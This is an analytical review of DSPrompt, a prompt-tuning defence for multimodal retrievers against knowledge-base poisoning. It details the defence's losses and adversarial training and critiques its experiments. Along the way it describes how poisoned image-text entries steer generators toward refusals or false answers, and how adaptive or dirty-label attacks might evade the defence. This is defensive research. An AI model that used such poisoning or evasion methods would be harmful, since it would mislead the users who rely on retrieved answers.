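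Placing the prompts after the start token matters only in the text encoder. In an image encoder, the program adds position information to the patches before it inserts the prompts, so the prompts' place in the sequence makes no difference, as Jia and colleagues point out. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's text encoder, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the text's embedding comes from the end token. Prompts near the beginning can therefore influence every word and the end token, while prompts placed after the end token would have no effect on the embedding. The start token comes before the prompts and cannot draw on them, so only later tokens can carry their corrections forward.

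### More prompts in the deeper layers

DSPrompt gives deeper layers more prompts than shallow ones. For layer ℓ of an encoder with L layers, the number is

$$m_\ell=r^{\lceil 3\ell/L\rceil-1},$$

where r is a growth factor and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The exponent is 0 in the first third of the layers, 1 in the second and 2 in the last. Liu and colleagues set r to 2. In an encoder with 12 layers, each of the first four layers then has one prompt, each of the next four has two and each of the last four has four. The total is 4 + 8 + 16 = 28.

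The schedule gives each encoder in the ViT-L/14 design a different total, because the image encoder has 24 layers and the text encoder has 12.

| Part of the encoder | Prompts per layer | Text encoder, 12 layers | Image encoder, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Middle third | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Last third | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | | 28 | 56 |

A prompt has 768 trainable numbers in the text encoder and 1,024 in the image encoder, so this retriever has a total of 78,848. This is far below the limit of 1% of the encoder's parameters that Liu and colleagues mention, which would be 860,000 even for the smaller ViT-Base image encoder.

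Liu and colleagues justify this schedule by saying that shallow layers represent edges and texture, while deep layers align images with texts and so determine the final similarity. If so, a perturbation would do most of its damage in the deep layers. Using few prompts in the shallow layers should protect the basic features that genuine entries depend on.

They cite *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) for this hierarchy, but its main finding is evidence against it. The paper compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, an older design that builds its representation of a picture from small neighbourhoods. The transformers' representations were much more uniform across layers, and even their lowest layers combined local information with information from across the picture.

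A different finding by Raghu and colleagues supports the schedule better. The class token passed through the first half of the network mostly unchanged, and the layers' own computations contributed much more to it in the second half. An image encoder that takes its embedding from this token therefore forms much of that embedding in its later layers. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) similarly found that, in CLIP, the last few attention layers have most of the direct effect on the image's embedding. Earlier layers still have an indirect effect, because they determine what the last layers receive.

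The two encoders in a CLIP-type retriever run separately, and the system compares only their final outputs. Prompts in the deep layers can therefore "align" images and texts only by changing where each ends up in the shared space. They cannot check whether an entry's image fits its text.

### The ranking loss

Training has to lower poisoned entries in the ranking and keep genuine ones where they are. DSPrompt uses the weighted sum of three losses,

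$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{q\to d}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{d\to q}+1.0\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{anc}} .$$

The first is the ranking loss. For a query q, a genuine entry d⁺ and a set N of entries that should rank lower, it is

$$\mathcal L_{q\to d}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in N}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}} ,$$

averaged over the queries in a batch. Here s is the cosine similarity under the current prompts. The fraction is the genuine entry's share of the total score, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1. The temperature τ is 0.07, the value at which Radford and colleagues started when they trained CLIP with the same kind of loss. At this temperature, a lead of 0.07 in similarity makes an entry's score 2.7 times as large.

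If N contains a single poisoned entry d⁻, the loss simplifies to

$$\log\Big(1+e^{(s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+))/0.07}\Big).$$

Before the defence, the mean similarities in the class attack on Places365 were 0.67 for genuine entries and 0.68 for poisoned ones. The exponent is 0.01/0.07 = 0.143, and the loss is log(1 + 1.154), about 0.77. With the trained prompts, the means were 0.64 for genuine entries and 0.53 for poisoned ones. The exponent is then −1.571, and the loss is log(1 + 0.208), about 0.19.

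| | Genuine | Poisoned | Genuine entry's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.67 | 0.68 | 46% | 0.77 |
| Equal similarity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.69 |
| With DSPrompt | 0.64 | 0.53 | 83% | 0.19 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. It would be the same if both fell by another 0.3, so minimising it does not require the genuine score to stay high in absolute terms. The loss also acts most strongly on the most dangerous poisoned entries. Its slope with respect to a poisoned entry's similarity is that entry's share divided by τ, which is 7.7 in the first row of the table and 2.5 in the last. Training therefore pushes a poisoned entry down less strongly once it is well below the genuine one.

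For each query in a batch of 32, N contains 33 entries that count as wrong answers: the genuine entries for the other 31 queries and two poisoned entries made for this query. Suppose the genuine entry for this query scores 0.67, the two poisoned entries 0.68 each and the other 31 entries 0.40 each. The two poisoned entries then account for 78% of the combined score of N. The other 31 still help to prevent the encoder from learning to reject poison while losing its ability to tell genuine entries apart.

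### Which entry counts as genuine

The ranking loss needs a genuine entry for every training query. Liu and colleagues use the top result that the original, undefended encoder returns from a clean store, without checking whether it answers the query.

Liu and colleagues took 5,000 training queries from the collection assembled for *UniIR*, in which every query has at least one entry labelled as relevant. They used a part based on OVEN, where a user submits a photograph with a question and the system looks for an image-text pair from Wikipedia. When *UniIR* tested an ordinary CLIP model on this task, the top five results included a labelled entry for only 38.8% of queries, so for at least 61% the top result was not labelled as relevant. That test compared only the images, because adding the text had made CLIP's results worse in preliminary trials. DSPrompt uses a different CLIP-type model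 and fuses image and text, so its proportion may differ, and some unlabelled entries may also be relevant.

In many training examples, the loss may thus raise an entry that shows the wrong building. This matters less if the aim is only to preserve the original ranking under attack. Training on the labels would also have aimed to improve retrieval. *UniIR* showed that fine-tuning can do this, with its CLIP-based model reaching 67.6% on the same measure. DSPrompt instead trains the defended retriever to repeat the original retriever's choices, including its mistakes.

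The procedure also depends on a clean store during training. If an attacker had already placed an entry at the top of the results for a training query, the procedure would treat it as genuine and train the soft prompts to keep it there.

### Protection against hubs and drift

The second loss reverses the direction. It starts from a genuine entry and rewards the encoder for placing that entry closer to its own query than to the other 31 queries in the batch. CLIP's original training also works in both directions, between images and texts, but weights them equally, whereas DSPrompt gives the reverse direction half the weight of the first.

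Liu and colleagues include this loss to suppress hubs. An entry that scores 0.60 with all 32 queries has a reverse loss of log 32, or 3.47. One that scores 0.67 with its own query and 0.40 with the other 31 has a loss of 0.50. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by making genuine entries more specific to their queries. Poisoned entries do not appear in this term, so the loss can affect an attacker's hub only indirectly.

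The third loss anchors the new embeddings to the old ones. With Φ₀ for the original encoder and Φ_θ for the encoder with prompts,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{anc}}=\lVert\Phi_\theta(q)-\Phi_0(q)\rVert^2+\lVert\Phi_\theta(d^+)-\Phi_0(d^+)\rVert^2 ,$$

again averaged over the batch. If both the query and the entry turn by 10 degrees, the loss is 0.06, and at 30 degrees it is 0.54. Small movements are therefore cheap if they separate poisoned entries from genuine ones, while large ones would use up most of what training gains in the ranking loss.

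Such an anchor is especially useful with prompts. *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) found that adding randomly initialised prompts at every layer of a vision-language model can strongly disturb its output, and warned that the model may then forget what it had learned or overfit. The anchor pulls the embeddings back from the first training step. However, it acts directly only on the training queries and their genuine entries, so any benefit to the rest of the store depends on what the prompts learn from those examples.

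DSPrompt anchors only clean material, whereas FARE also ties perturbed pictures to their original positions. In DSPrompt, a poisoned entry can go anywhere as long as it ranks below the genuine one. The prompts can achieve this by reducing the effect of the perturbation, as Liu and colleagues intend, or by learning to recognise typical features of the training poison, including the wording of its text, and the ranking loss rewards both equally.

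### Training against the current retriever

The poison in the training set has to change as the prompts change. An attacker's perturbation is tuned to one particular encoder, so adding almost any prompts could spoil an image optimised against the original. If the program used the same poisoned images throughout, the ranking loss might fall quickly while the encoder stayed just as sensitive to new perturbations. DSPrompt therefore makes new poisoned entries at every step, optimised against the retriever with its current prompts. With θ for all the prompts and 𝒯 for a pool of candidate texts, the training problem is

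$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\theta;q,d^+,\tilde d)\big],\qquad \tilde d=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;T\in\mathcal T}\ s_\theta\big(q,(I_0+\delta,T)\big).$$

The simulated attacker looks for the entry d̃ most similar to the query. The ranking loss rises with that similarity, so this entry is also the hardest for the defender. The program approximates the solution in three steps.

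First, the program chooses a text from a set of candidates, which it builds in one of two ways, picked at random for each poisoned entry. It either combines the genuine caption of an unrelated entry with a refusal to answer, or combines the user's question with a specific false answer and a supporting description, both written by a language model. In one example, the language model describes a plastic bin on the pavement outside a theatre as metal. The program scores each candidate together with an unperturbed picture and keeps the one closest to the query under the current prompts.

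Next, it holds this text fixed and perturbs the picture with 20 steps of PGD, computing the gradients through the encoder with its current prompts. Finally, it calculates the three losses for the batch and updates the prompts to reduce them.

The two-stage search is faster than testing every text with its own optimised picture, but it can miss the strongest combination. A text that ranks second with the unperturbed picture might rank first once PGD has adapted the picture to it. The images also vary more than the texts. The language model writes its false answer and description once per query, before training, and the program then only chooses among 22 fixed ways of wording them. There are four wordings for the refusals. With 5,000 queries, two poisoned entries for each and 40 passes through the data, the prompts are trained against about 400,000 newly optimised pictures.

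Researchers had already used this kind of training with prompts to make CLIP a more robust classifier. *MoAPT* (2025) lists several such methods, which tune prompts for the text encoder or for both encoders. Usually, the attacker perturbs a picture so that CLIP misclassifies it, and training adjusts the prompts to restore the right class. DSPrompt uses a ranking instead of a class label and lets the attacker change both parts of an entry.

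*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports that adversarially trained prompts improve robustness on the classes used in training but overfit to them, so they protect new classes poorly. A retriever has no fixed classes, but its prompts could overfit to the subjects of the 5,000 training queries or to the kinds of poison the simulated attacker produces. Liu and colleagues rely on the constantly changing poison to prevent the second kind of overfitting.

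### Putting the defended retriever into use

After training, the operator fixes the prompts and uses them to re-embed every image and text in the knowledge base. The new embeddings replace the old ones, and the system encodes each new query with the same prompts. It then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search and passes the top entries to the generator, whose weights and instructions stay the same. The store still holds one vector of the same size per entry, so the index does not grow.

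The operator needs to encode both queries and entries with the new prompts. The anchor keeps the new embeddings near the old ones, but small differences still matter when a poisoned entry leads by only 0.01. If the operator encoded new queries with the prompts but searched the old embeddings, each poisoned entry would keep the position that the attacker had optimised. The operator therefore has to re-embed the store to weaken poison already in it. The defended encoder embeds later entries as they are added.

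The defence does not label or delete poisoned entries, and the operator does not need to know which ones they are. A poisoned entry stays in the store with a lower similarity to the queries it targets. At a similarity of 0.53, it drops out of the top three results passed to the generator if at least three genuine entries score higher, but it can remain there if the store has little on the subject.

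The original weights stay frozen, so the operator can also reverse the change by removing the prompts and restoring the old index. Updating the prompts, for example after training against a new attack, requires embedding the entire store again. The OVEN-Wiki store used in the class attack contains 2 million images and 2 million texts, all of which would need embedding each time.

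## What DSPrompt's experiments show and leave untested

Liu and colleagues tested DSPrompt against the class version of PoisonedEye, the global attack from MM-PoisonRAG and the clean-label attack from *Poisoned-MRAG*. They made the poisoned entries with each attack's published procedure, which optimises pictures against an ordinary retriever, so the results show how well DSPrompt defends against attackers who do not know it is in use.

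### Results beside no defence and RoCLIP

The only other defence in the tests was RoCLIP-style re-matching, which pairs each retrieved picture with the caption closest to it. In the table, answer fidelity is the share of queries for which the system under attack gives the same answer as an undefended system with a clean store.

| Queries and attack | Defence | Poison ranked first | Poison in top 3 | Attacker's answer | Answer fidelity | Retrieval fidelity |
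|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, PoisonedEye | None | 82.30% | 88.05% | 81.15% | 17.70% | – |
| | RoCLIP | 25.75% | 29.32% | 26.03% | 70.96% | 80.26% |
| | DSPrompt | 6.71% | 6.96% | 6.66% | 93.18% | 98.84% |
| ImageNet, PoisonedEye | None | 71.40% | 88.84% | 62.67% | 39.84% | – |
| | RoCLIP | 57.56% | 66.96% | 32.30% | 60.10% | 73.23% |
| | DSPrompt | 4.40% | 5.40% | 4.40% | 95.40% | 99.23% |
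| WebQA, global | None | 73.00% | 94.00% | 87.00% | 14.74% | – |
| | RoCLIP | 67.00% | 83.00% | 38.00% | 17.00% | 74.70% |
| | DSPrompt | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.64% | 80.21% | 69.54% |
| InfoSeek, clean-label | None | 100.00% | 100.00% | 60.00% | 30.00% | – |
| | RoCLIP | 83.00% | 100.00% | 58.00% | 56.00% | 74.70% |
| | DSPrompt | 18.00% | 18.00% | 12.00% | 70.00% | 92.88% |

DSPrompt had the lowest attack success rate in all four tests, and RoCLIP did better only on retrieval fidelity for WebQA. The poison retrieval rates understate RoCLIP's protection, because RoCLIP can leave a poisoned picture in the results but replace the picture's text. On ImageNet, a poisoned entry reached the top three for 66.96% of queries under RoCLIP, but only 32.30% of queries received the attacker's answer.

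In these figures, a poisoned item still ranked first for 18% of InfoSeek queries with DSPrompt, although Liu and colleagues write that it reduced this share to single digits on all four benchmarks. They also describe the loss of retrieval quality as close to nothing, which is not true of WebQA.

The PoisonedEye tests were harder for RoCLIP than for DSPrompt. They used the variant that Zhang and colleagues designed to survive re-matching, which is RoCLIP's defence. This variant gives 40% of its objective's weight to keeping the picture close to its malicious text, so part of the optimisation was aimed at a defence other than DSPrompt. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that using this variant gives DSPrompt "the hardest test".

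RoCLIP is also a narrow baseline. FARE would have been a closer comparison because, like DSPrompt, it trains an encoder against PGD, though it changes all the weights. Testing DSPrompt and FARE on the same poisoned store would show whether a few prompt vectors can protect a retriever as well as full fine-tuning. The paper mentions IRAG, the defence that compares several references, only as related work.

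### How many queries the figures come from

Liu and colleagues made poison for 50 InfoSeek targets, so the 12% attack success rate and 18% poison retrieval rate with DSPrompt probably represent six and nine queries. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 24% for attack success and 10% to 31% for retrieval. The undefended rate of 60% has an interval of 46% to 72%, so there is a clear improvement, but its size is uncertain.

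The percentages also suggest that the three rows for a dataset do not always come from the same number of queries. On Places365, all four of RoCLIP's security and answer figures match whole numbers of queries out of 365, or one query per category (25.75%, for example, is 94 out of 365). The figures for DSPrompt and the undefended system fit 3,650 queries, or ten per category. On WebQA, RoCLIP's figures are whole percentages, as a test on 100 questions would give, but DSPrompt's 0.28% requires at least several hundred questions.

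These differences are too small to explain DSPrompt's lead, but they make the smaller gaps in the table less certain. With 365 queries, RoCLIP's attack success rate on Places365 would have a confidence interval of about 22% to 31%, far above 6.66%. RoCLIP's retrieval fidelity is 74.70% on both WebQA and InfoSeek, an unlikely coincidence for unrelated datasets. If one of these figures is a copying error, the comparison in which RoCLIP does better may be wrong.

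RoCLIP's results on InfoSeek are also odd, because 58% of answers counted as the attacker's and 56% as the clean system's. These add up to 114%, so if both figures cover the same queries, at least 14% of the answers counted as both. That could happen if the attacker's answer is a refusal and the clean system often refuses too. The generator's prompt does include an instruction to reply that the context is insufficient when no retrieved document is relevant. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the clean system's answers count as attack successes, so readers cannot tell from the table how many of the remaining attack successes DSPrompt could have prevented.

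An average can also hide targets that the defence does not protect at all. On Places365, poison ranked first for about 245 of the 3,650 queries with DSPrompt, and second or third for only about nine more. Without a defence, it ranked second or third for about 210. If the prompts had lowered all poisoned entries by similar amounts, more of them should have ranked second or third. The prompts may fail almost completely against a few poisoned entries. The 245 queries would equal all ten queries in 24 or 25 of the 365 categories.

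Results for each category would settle this, but the paper gives only averages. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that in research on poisoned training data, averages over randomly chosen targets obscure the worst case, and that this matters for defences as well as attacks. For an operator, a 7% risk on every subject is different from near-certain failure on one subject in fifteen, because an attacker can test categories in advance and choose a weak one.

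### What the fidelity scores measure

Retrieval fidelity compares the entries that the defended retriever returns, R_def, with those that the original one returns, R_raw, using the original encoder Φ₀ to score both:

$$\mathrm{SUF@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\sum_{d\in R_{\mathrm{def}}(q)}\cos(\Phi_0(q),\Phi_0(d))}{\sum_{d\in R_{\mathrm{raw}}(q)}\cos(\Phi_0(q),\Phi_0(d))} .$$

The score can be near 100% even when the defended retriever returns entirely different entries. Suppose the original retriever returns three entries about the right castle, each with a similarity of 0.80, and the defended one returns three about a different castle, each with 0.79. The score would be 98.75%, almost the same as DSPrompt's result on Places365. The score also falls when the defended retriever finds a better entry that the original encoder ranked lower.

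A score of 69.54% is harder to dismiss, because it corresponds to replacing entries with a similarity of 0.80 by entries with 0.56. One possible cause is that every training query combined a photograph with a question, while WebQA users only type a question. The loss that anchors new embeddings to old ones was never applied to text-only queries, so their embeddings may have moved further.

The answers on WebQA changed too. Only 0.64% were the attacker's and 80.21% matched the clean system's, leaving about 19% that matched neither. Poison reached the top three for only 0.56% of questions, so it cannot have caused many of these changes. Some may come from randomness in the generator, which rerunning the clean system would have measured. The rest are a side effect of the prompts.

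The tests also do not show whether the changed answers are worse. Answer fidelity uses the clean system's answer as its reference, even if that answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues report neither accuracy against the correct answers nor the defended system's accuracy on a clean store, which is what most operators would have most of the time.

### Attacks called unseen

Liu and colleagues count PoisonedEye as the attack used in DSPrompt's training and the other two as unseen. They take the WebQA and InfoSeek results as evidence that the prompts learned a general correction. The design of the training poison suggests grouping the three attacks differently. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

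| Poison | The picture moves towards | Text | Largest pixel change | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPrompt's training | One query | The question with a false answer and description, or an unrelated caption with a refusal | 0.050 | 20 |
| PoisonedEye, class | The centre of 60 pictures | A refusal | 0.0625 | 100 |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global | All questions at once | A claim to be relevant to any question | No limit | 500 |
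| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | One query | The question with an answer and description | 0.063 | 300 |

By this comparison, the clean-label attack is the closest to the training poison. Both perturb a picture to raise its fused similarity with one query, and both copy the user's question into the text. The clean-label attack differs in starting from a picture generated to fit its text and running PGD for longer. DSPrompt did worst against this attack, which suggests that it has limited strength against a method similar to the one it was trained on, rather than that it transfers poorly to a new one.

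The global attack's picture differs more from the training poison, but its text does not. One of the 22 wordings used in training states that the picture and its caption are relevant to the question, then specifies the answer to give. The caption in Ha and colleagues' global attack states this relevance in nearly the same words. The training program kept only the wording closest to each query, and the paper does not report how often it selected this one. A retriever trained to rank that wording low could still have recognised the global poison partly by its text.

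WebQA may not have been entirely new either, because the example Liu and colleagues use to explain the training texts, about a bin outside a theatre, reads like a WebQA question. They say that the 5,000 training queries came from the OVEN part of the *UniIR* collection, where questions ask which entity a picture shows, and did not overlap with the test queries. The theatre example may come from an earlier version of the training set or may only be an illustration.

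All three test attacks had larger pixel budgets and more PGD steps than the training attack, which counts in DSPrompt's favour. But the clean-label test was weaker than the original attack. *Poisoned-MRAG* allows changes of 32 out of 255 brightness levels by default and takes 400 steps, while Liu and colleagues allowed 16 and took 300, although they say they ran every attack at its originally reported strength. In the original experiments on InfoSeek, halving the budget reduced attack success from 94% to 88%. Halving it could have a larger effect against a defended retriever, because a poisoned entry that has lost similarity needs a bigger perturbation to regain it.

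In a control experiment, *Poisoned-MRAG* left out the perturbation but kept the rest of the clean-label entry, and the attack still succeeded for 28% of InfoSeek queries. A defence that only cancelled perturbations would therefore leave a success rate of roughly 28%. With DSPrompt the rate was 12%, which hints that its prompts also respond to the text, though the two experiments used different retrievers and generators and only 50 queries each.

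### More poison and different prompts

On Places365, DSPrompt's results hardly changed as the number of poisoned entries per category rose.

| Entries per category | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, DSPrompt | Poison in top 3, DSPrompt | Answer fidelity, DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.15% | 6.66% | 6.96% | 93.18% |
| 3 | 82.71% | 6.68% | 6.99% | 93.07% |
| 5 | 82.77% | 6.71% | 6.99% | 93.04% |
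| 10 | 82.77% | 6.71% | 6.99% | 93.04% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence works even against dense clusters of poison, but the extra entries add little to the test because they all aim at the same centre and barely help the attacker even when the system is undefended. An attacker with ten entries could aim them at ten different parts of the category, as M3Att does with its clusters of X-rays. This would also give the attacker ten chances to find a point where the prompts work badly.

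In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues varied where the prompts go and how many each layer receives. They trained each version for 13 passes through the data instead of 40. The upper rows of the table use four prompts in each layer that has any, and the last three rows vary the number of prompts in the shallow, middle and deep layers.

| Prompts | Poison ranked first | Poison in top 3 | Attacker's answer | Retrieval fidelity | Answer fidelity |
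|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 77% | 66% | – | 32% |
| Shallow layers only | 17% | 18% | 18% | 99.41% | 67% |
| Middle layers only | 16% | 24% | 16% | 99.55% | 66% |
| Deep layers only | 12% | 22% | 12% | 97.27% | 69% |
| All layers | 15% | 21% | 15% | 99.28% | 69% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 17% | 19% | 16% | 99.37% | 65% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 16% | 23% | 16% | 99.38% | 66% |
| 1, 2, 4 (DSPrompt) | 14% | 19% | 15% | 99.34% | 65% |

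Every version tested cut the attack success rate from 66% to between 12% and 18%. The choice among them made much less difference. DSPrompt's schedule had an attack success rate only one point lower than the uniform and reversed schedules. Its retrieval fidelity was the lowest of the three by a few hundredths of a point, although Liu and colleagues say it preserves clean retrieval better. Prompts in the deep layers alone gave the lowest attack success rate and tied for the highest answer fidelity.

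Differences this small could easily be chance. If the ten queries in a category tend to succeed or fail together, the test has an effective sample size of about 365, and a rate of 15% has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points either way. The paper reports one set of results per version, so it does not show how much the results would vary if training started from different random prompts. The description of the encoder is also unclear, because the paper names ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has 24 layers, but the experiment divides 12 layers into three groups.

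Answer fidelity is much lower here than in the main results. With DSPrompt's schedule, 15% of answers were the attacker's and 65% matched the clean system's, so about 20% matched neither, compared with almost none in the main test on the same dataset. Shorter training could explain the higher attack success rate, but it is less clear why it would change so many answers when retrieval fidelity is above 99%.

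The experiment does not test the parts of DSPrompt that set it apart from other prompt tuning. It includes no version trained on fixed poison, which would show whether making new poison at every step helps, and it never removes any of the three losses. The most important omission is a version whose prompts are trained without poison. Those prompts would change the encoder without making it robust, so testing them would show how much of the poison stops working simply because the encoder has changed.

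### Three extra seconds per query

In the class attack on Places365, the undefended system took an average of 3.60 seconds per query. With DSPrompt it took 6.67 seconds, or 1.85 times as long, and with RoCLIP it took 11.06 seconds, or 3.08 times as long. All three made one call to the generator per query.

Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the encoder with its added prompts, but this is unlikely. The schedule adds an average of 2.3 prompts per layer to the 257 tokens in the image encoder, which increases its computation by about 1%. Encoding one photograph normally takes a small fraction of a second on a graphics processor, so even doubling that time would not add three seconds.

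The length of the answers is a more likely cause. A generator writes one token at a time, and under attack the undefended system usually wrote only "I don't know". With DSPrompt, it usually answered the question. Suppose a refusal takes r seconds in total and an ordinary answer takes a seconds, whichever retriever is in use. Weighting these times by the attack success rates gives

$$0.812\,r+0.188\,a=3.60,\qquad 0.067\,r+0.933\,a=6.67 .$$

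The solution is about 2.8 seconds for a refusal and 6.9 seconds for an ordinary answer, which are plausible times for a model with 7 billion parameters. If those times are right, the prompts would add almost no time, and the undefended system would be faster only because the attack had shortened its answers. By the same calculation, RoCLIP would take 5.9 seconds, so re-matching would account for the other 5.2 seconds.

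Another possible explanation is that the experiment encoded candidate entries anew for each query, which could take seconds. The paper describes the system both as embedding the store in advance and as embedding documents again "at inference". An operator who embeds the store once would avoid this delay. Timing encoding, search and generation separately for both systems on a clean store would distinguish the two explanations.

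### Training and re-indexing

DSPrompt moves most of its computation to training. Training makes 400,000 poisoned pictures at 20 PGD steps each, for a total of eight million steps. Each step runs the picture forward through the encoder and then computes the gradient backwards, and together these take about twice as much work as embedding the picture. The eight million steps are therefore roughly equivalent to embedding 16 million pictures, eight times the 2 million in the OVEN-Wiki store. If a graphics processor embeds 500 pictures per second, training takes about nine hours and re-embedding the store's pictures takes a little over one. Scoring the candidate texts, updating the prompts and embedding the store's captions add to these times.

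This is a modest expense for a large service, though it recurs whenever the operator changes the base encoder or retrains the prompts. For a small archive with a few thousand pictures, training would make up almost all of the expense. The archive could instead use prompts someone else had trained, but an attacker could then obtain the same prompts.

Whether DSPrompt saves computation overall depends on what causes the unexplained three extra seconds per query. If the defence itself causes them, they add up to another nine hours after about 10,000 queries. If they come from longer answers, the defence adds almost no time per query and compares much more favourably with RoCLIP.

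### Poison made for another encoder

The most important missing test is an adaptive attack. The poisoned images in the experiments were made to attack the original encoder, but the defended system searches with a different one. Almost any change to the encoder could make some of the poison fail, so a low attack success rate does not show whether the prompts made the encoder less sensitive to perturbations in general or only changed which perturbations work against it.

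The results do not rule out the less favourable explanation. DSPrompt worked best against the global attack, and Ha and colleagues had already found that this attack's noise pictures lost much of their effect when passed through other encoders. However, DSPrompt's anchor keeps the embeddings of clean entries close to the old ones, so its encoder differs less from the original than a separately trained model does.

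Research on image classifiers has shown that testing a defence only against fixed attacks can be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless to an attacker, without removing the perturbations that fool the model. Attacks designed to get around this obstacle defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though most of the original papers had included some form of test with attacks adapted to the defence. Researchers now expect a defence to be tested against attacks designed specifically for it, because a real attacker who learns about the defence can change methods in ways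 the defender cannot know in advance.

The same history gives some reason for optimism about DSPrompt, because the two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on useless gradients both used forms of adversarial training, as DSPrompt does. But DSPrompt trains fewer than 80,000 parameters and keeps the rest of the network frozen, and its simulated attacker takes only 20 steps. Training could produce prompts that block those 20 steps but remain vulnerable to stronger perturbations, which an attacker could find by taking more steps.

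A basic adaptive attack could reuse the simulated attacker from training, running it once more against the final prompts. For the 250 clean-label pictures, at 300 steps each, this would take 75,000 steps, less than 1% of the number used in training. Liu and colleagues do not report such a run, or how close to the query the simulated attacker could still bring its poison at the end of training.

A more thorough evaluation would start PGD from several random perturbations, use more steps and larger budgets, and include attacks that work without gradients, in case the prompts make gradients misleading. It would also let the attacker write texts unlike the 26 wordings used in training. An attack success rate that stayed near 7% under these conditions would strongly support the claim that the prompts correct the encoder's oversensitivity.

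If an operator kept the prompts secret, the attacker could not compute exact gradients, but could still train several sets of prompts by the published method and look for a picture that works against all of them. How well such pictures would transfer to the operator's prompts is unknown. A brief search in October 2026 found no later version of the paper, replication or published reply, so the existing results all come from the group that designed the defence.

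### Attacks missing from the tests

The tests also omit attacks that need no perturbation, such as the dirty-label version of *Poisoned-MRAG*, which was more successful than the clean-label version that Liu and colleagues chose. The dirty-label attack uses a copy of the user's own photograph, so DSPrompt could lower such an entry only through its text. DSPrompt may have learned to do so for texts that repeat the user's question, since much of the poison it was trained on repeats it. But the attacker can leave the question out, and in the original tests the dirty-label attack still succeeded without it for 76% of queries on both InfoSeek and OVEN.

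DSPrompt's experiments also leave out MM-MEPA, an attack whose genuine pictures and ordinary-sounding captions give the prompts no obvious sign of poison. The test system would have suited this attack well, since its retriever scores captions and its generator reads them.

Vis-Poison, by contrast, could not have worked in that system, because the generator receives only captions and Liang and colleagues put the false evidence in the picture. A success rate of zero would result from the caption-only input, not from the prompts. The same applies to *One Pic is All it Takes*, where each entry is a picture of a page and has no caption to pass to the generator.

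Many multimodal systems give retrieved pictures to the generator, because the answer is often visible only in them. In such a system, a poisoned entry that DSPrompt fails to push out of the results can mislead the generator through its picture as well as its text. The caption-only tests may therefore underestimate attack success rates in these systems, even if the retriever performs equally well.
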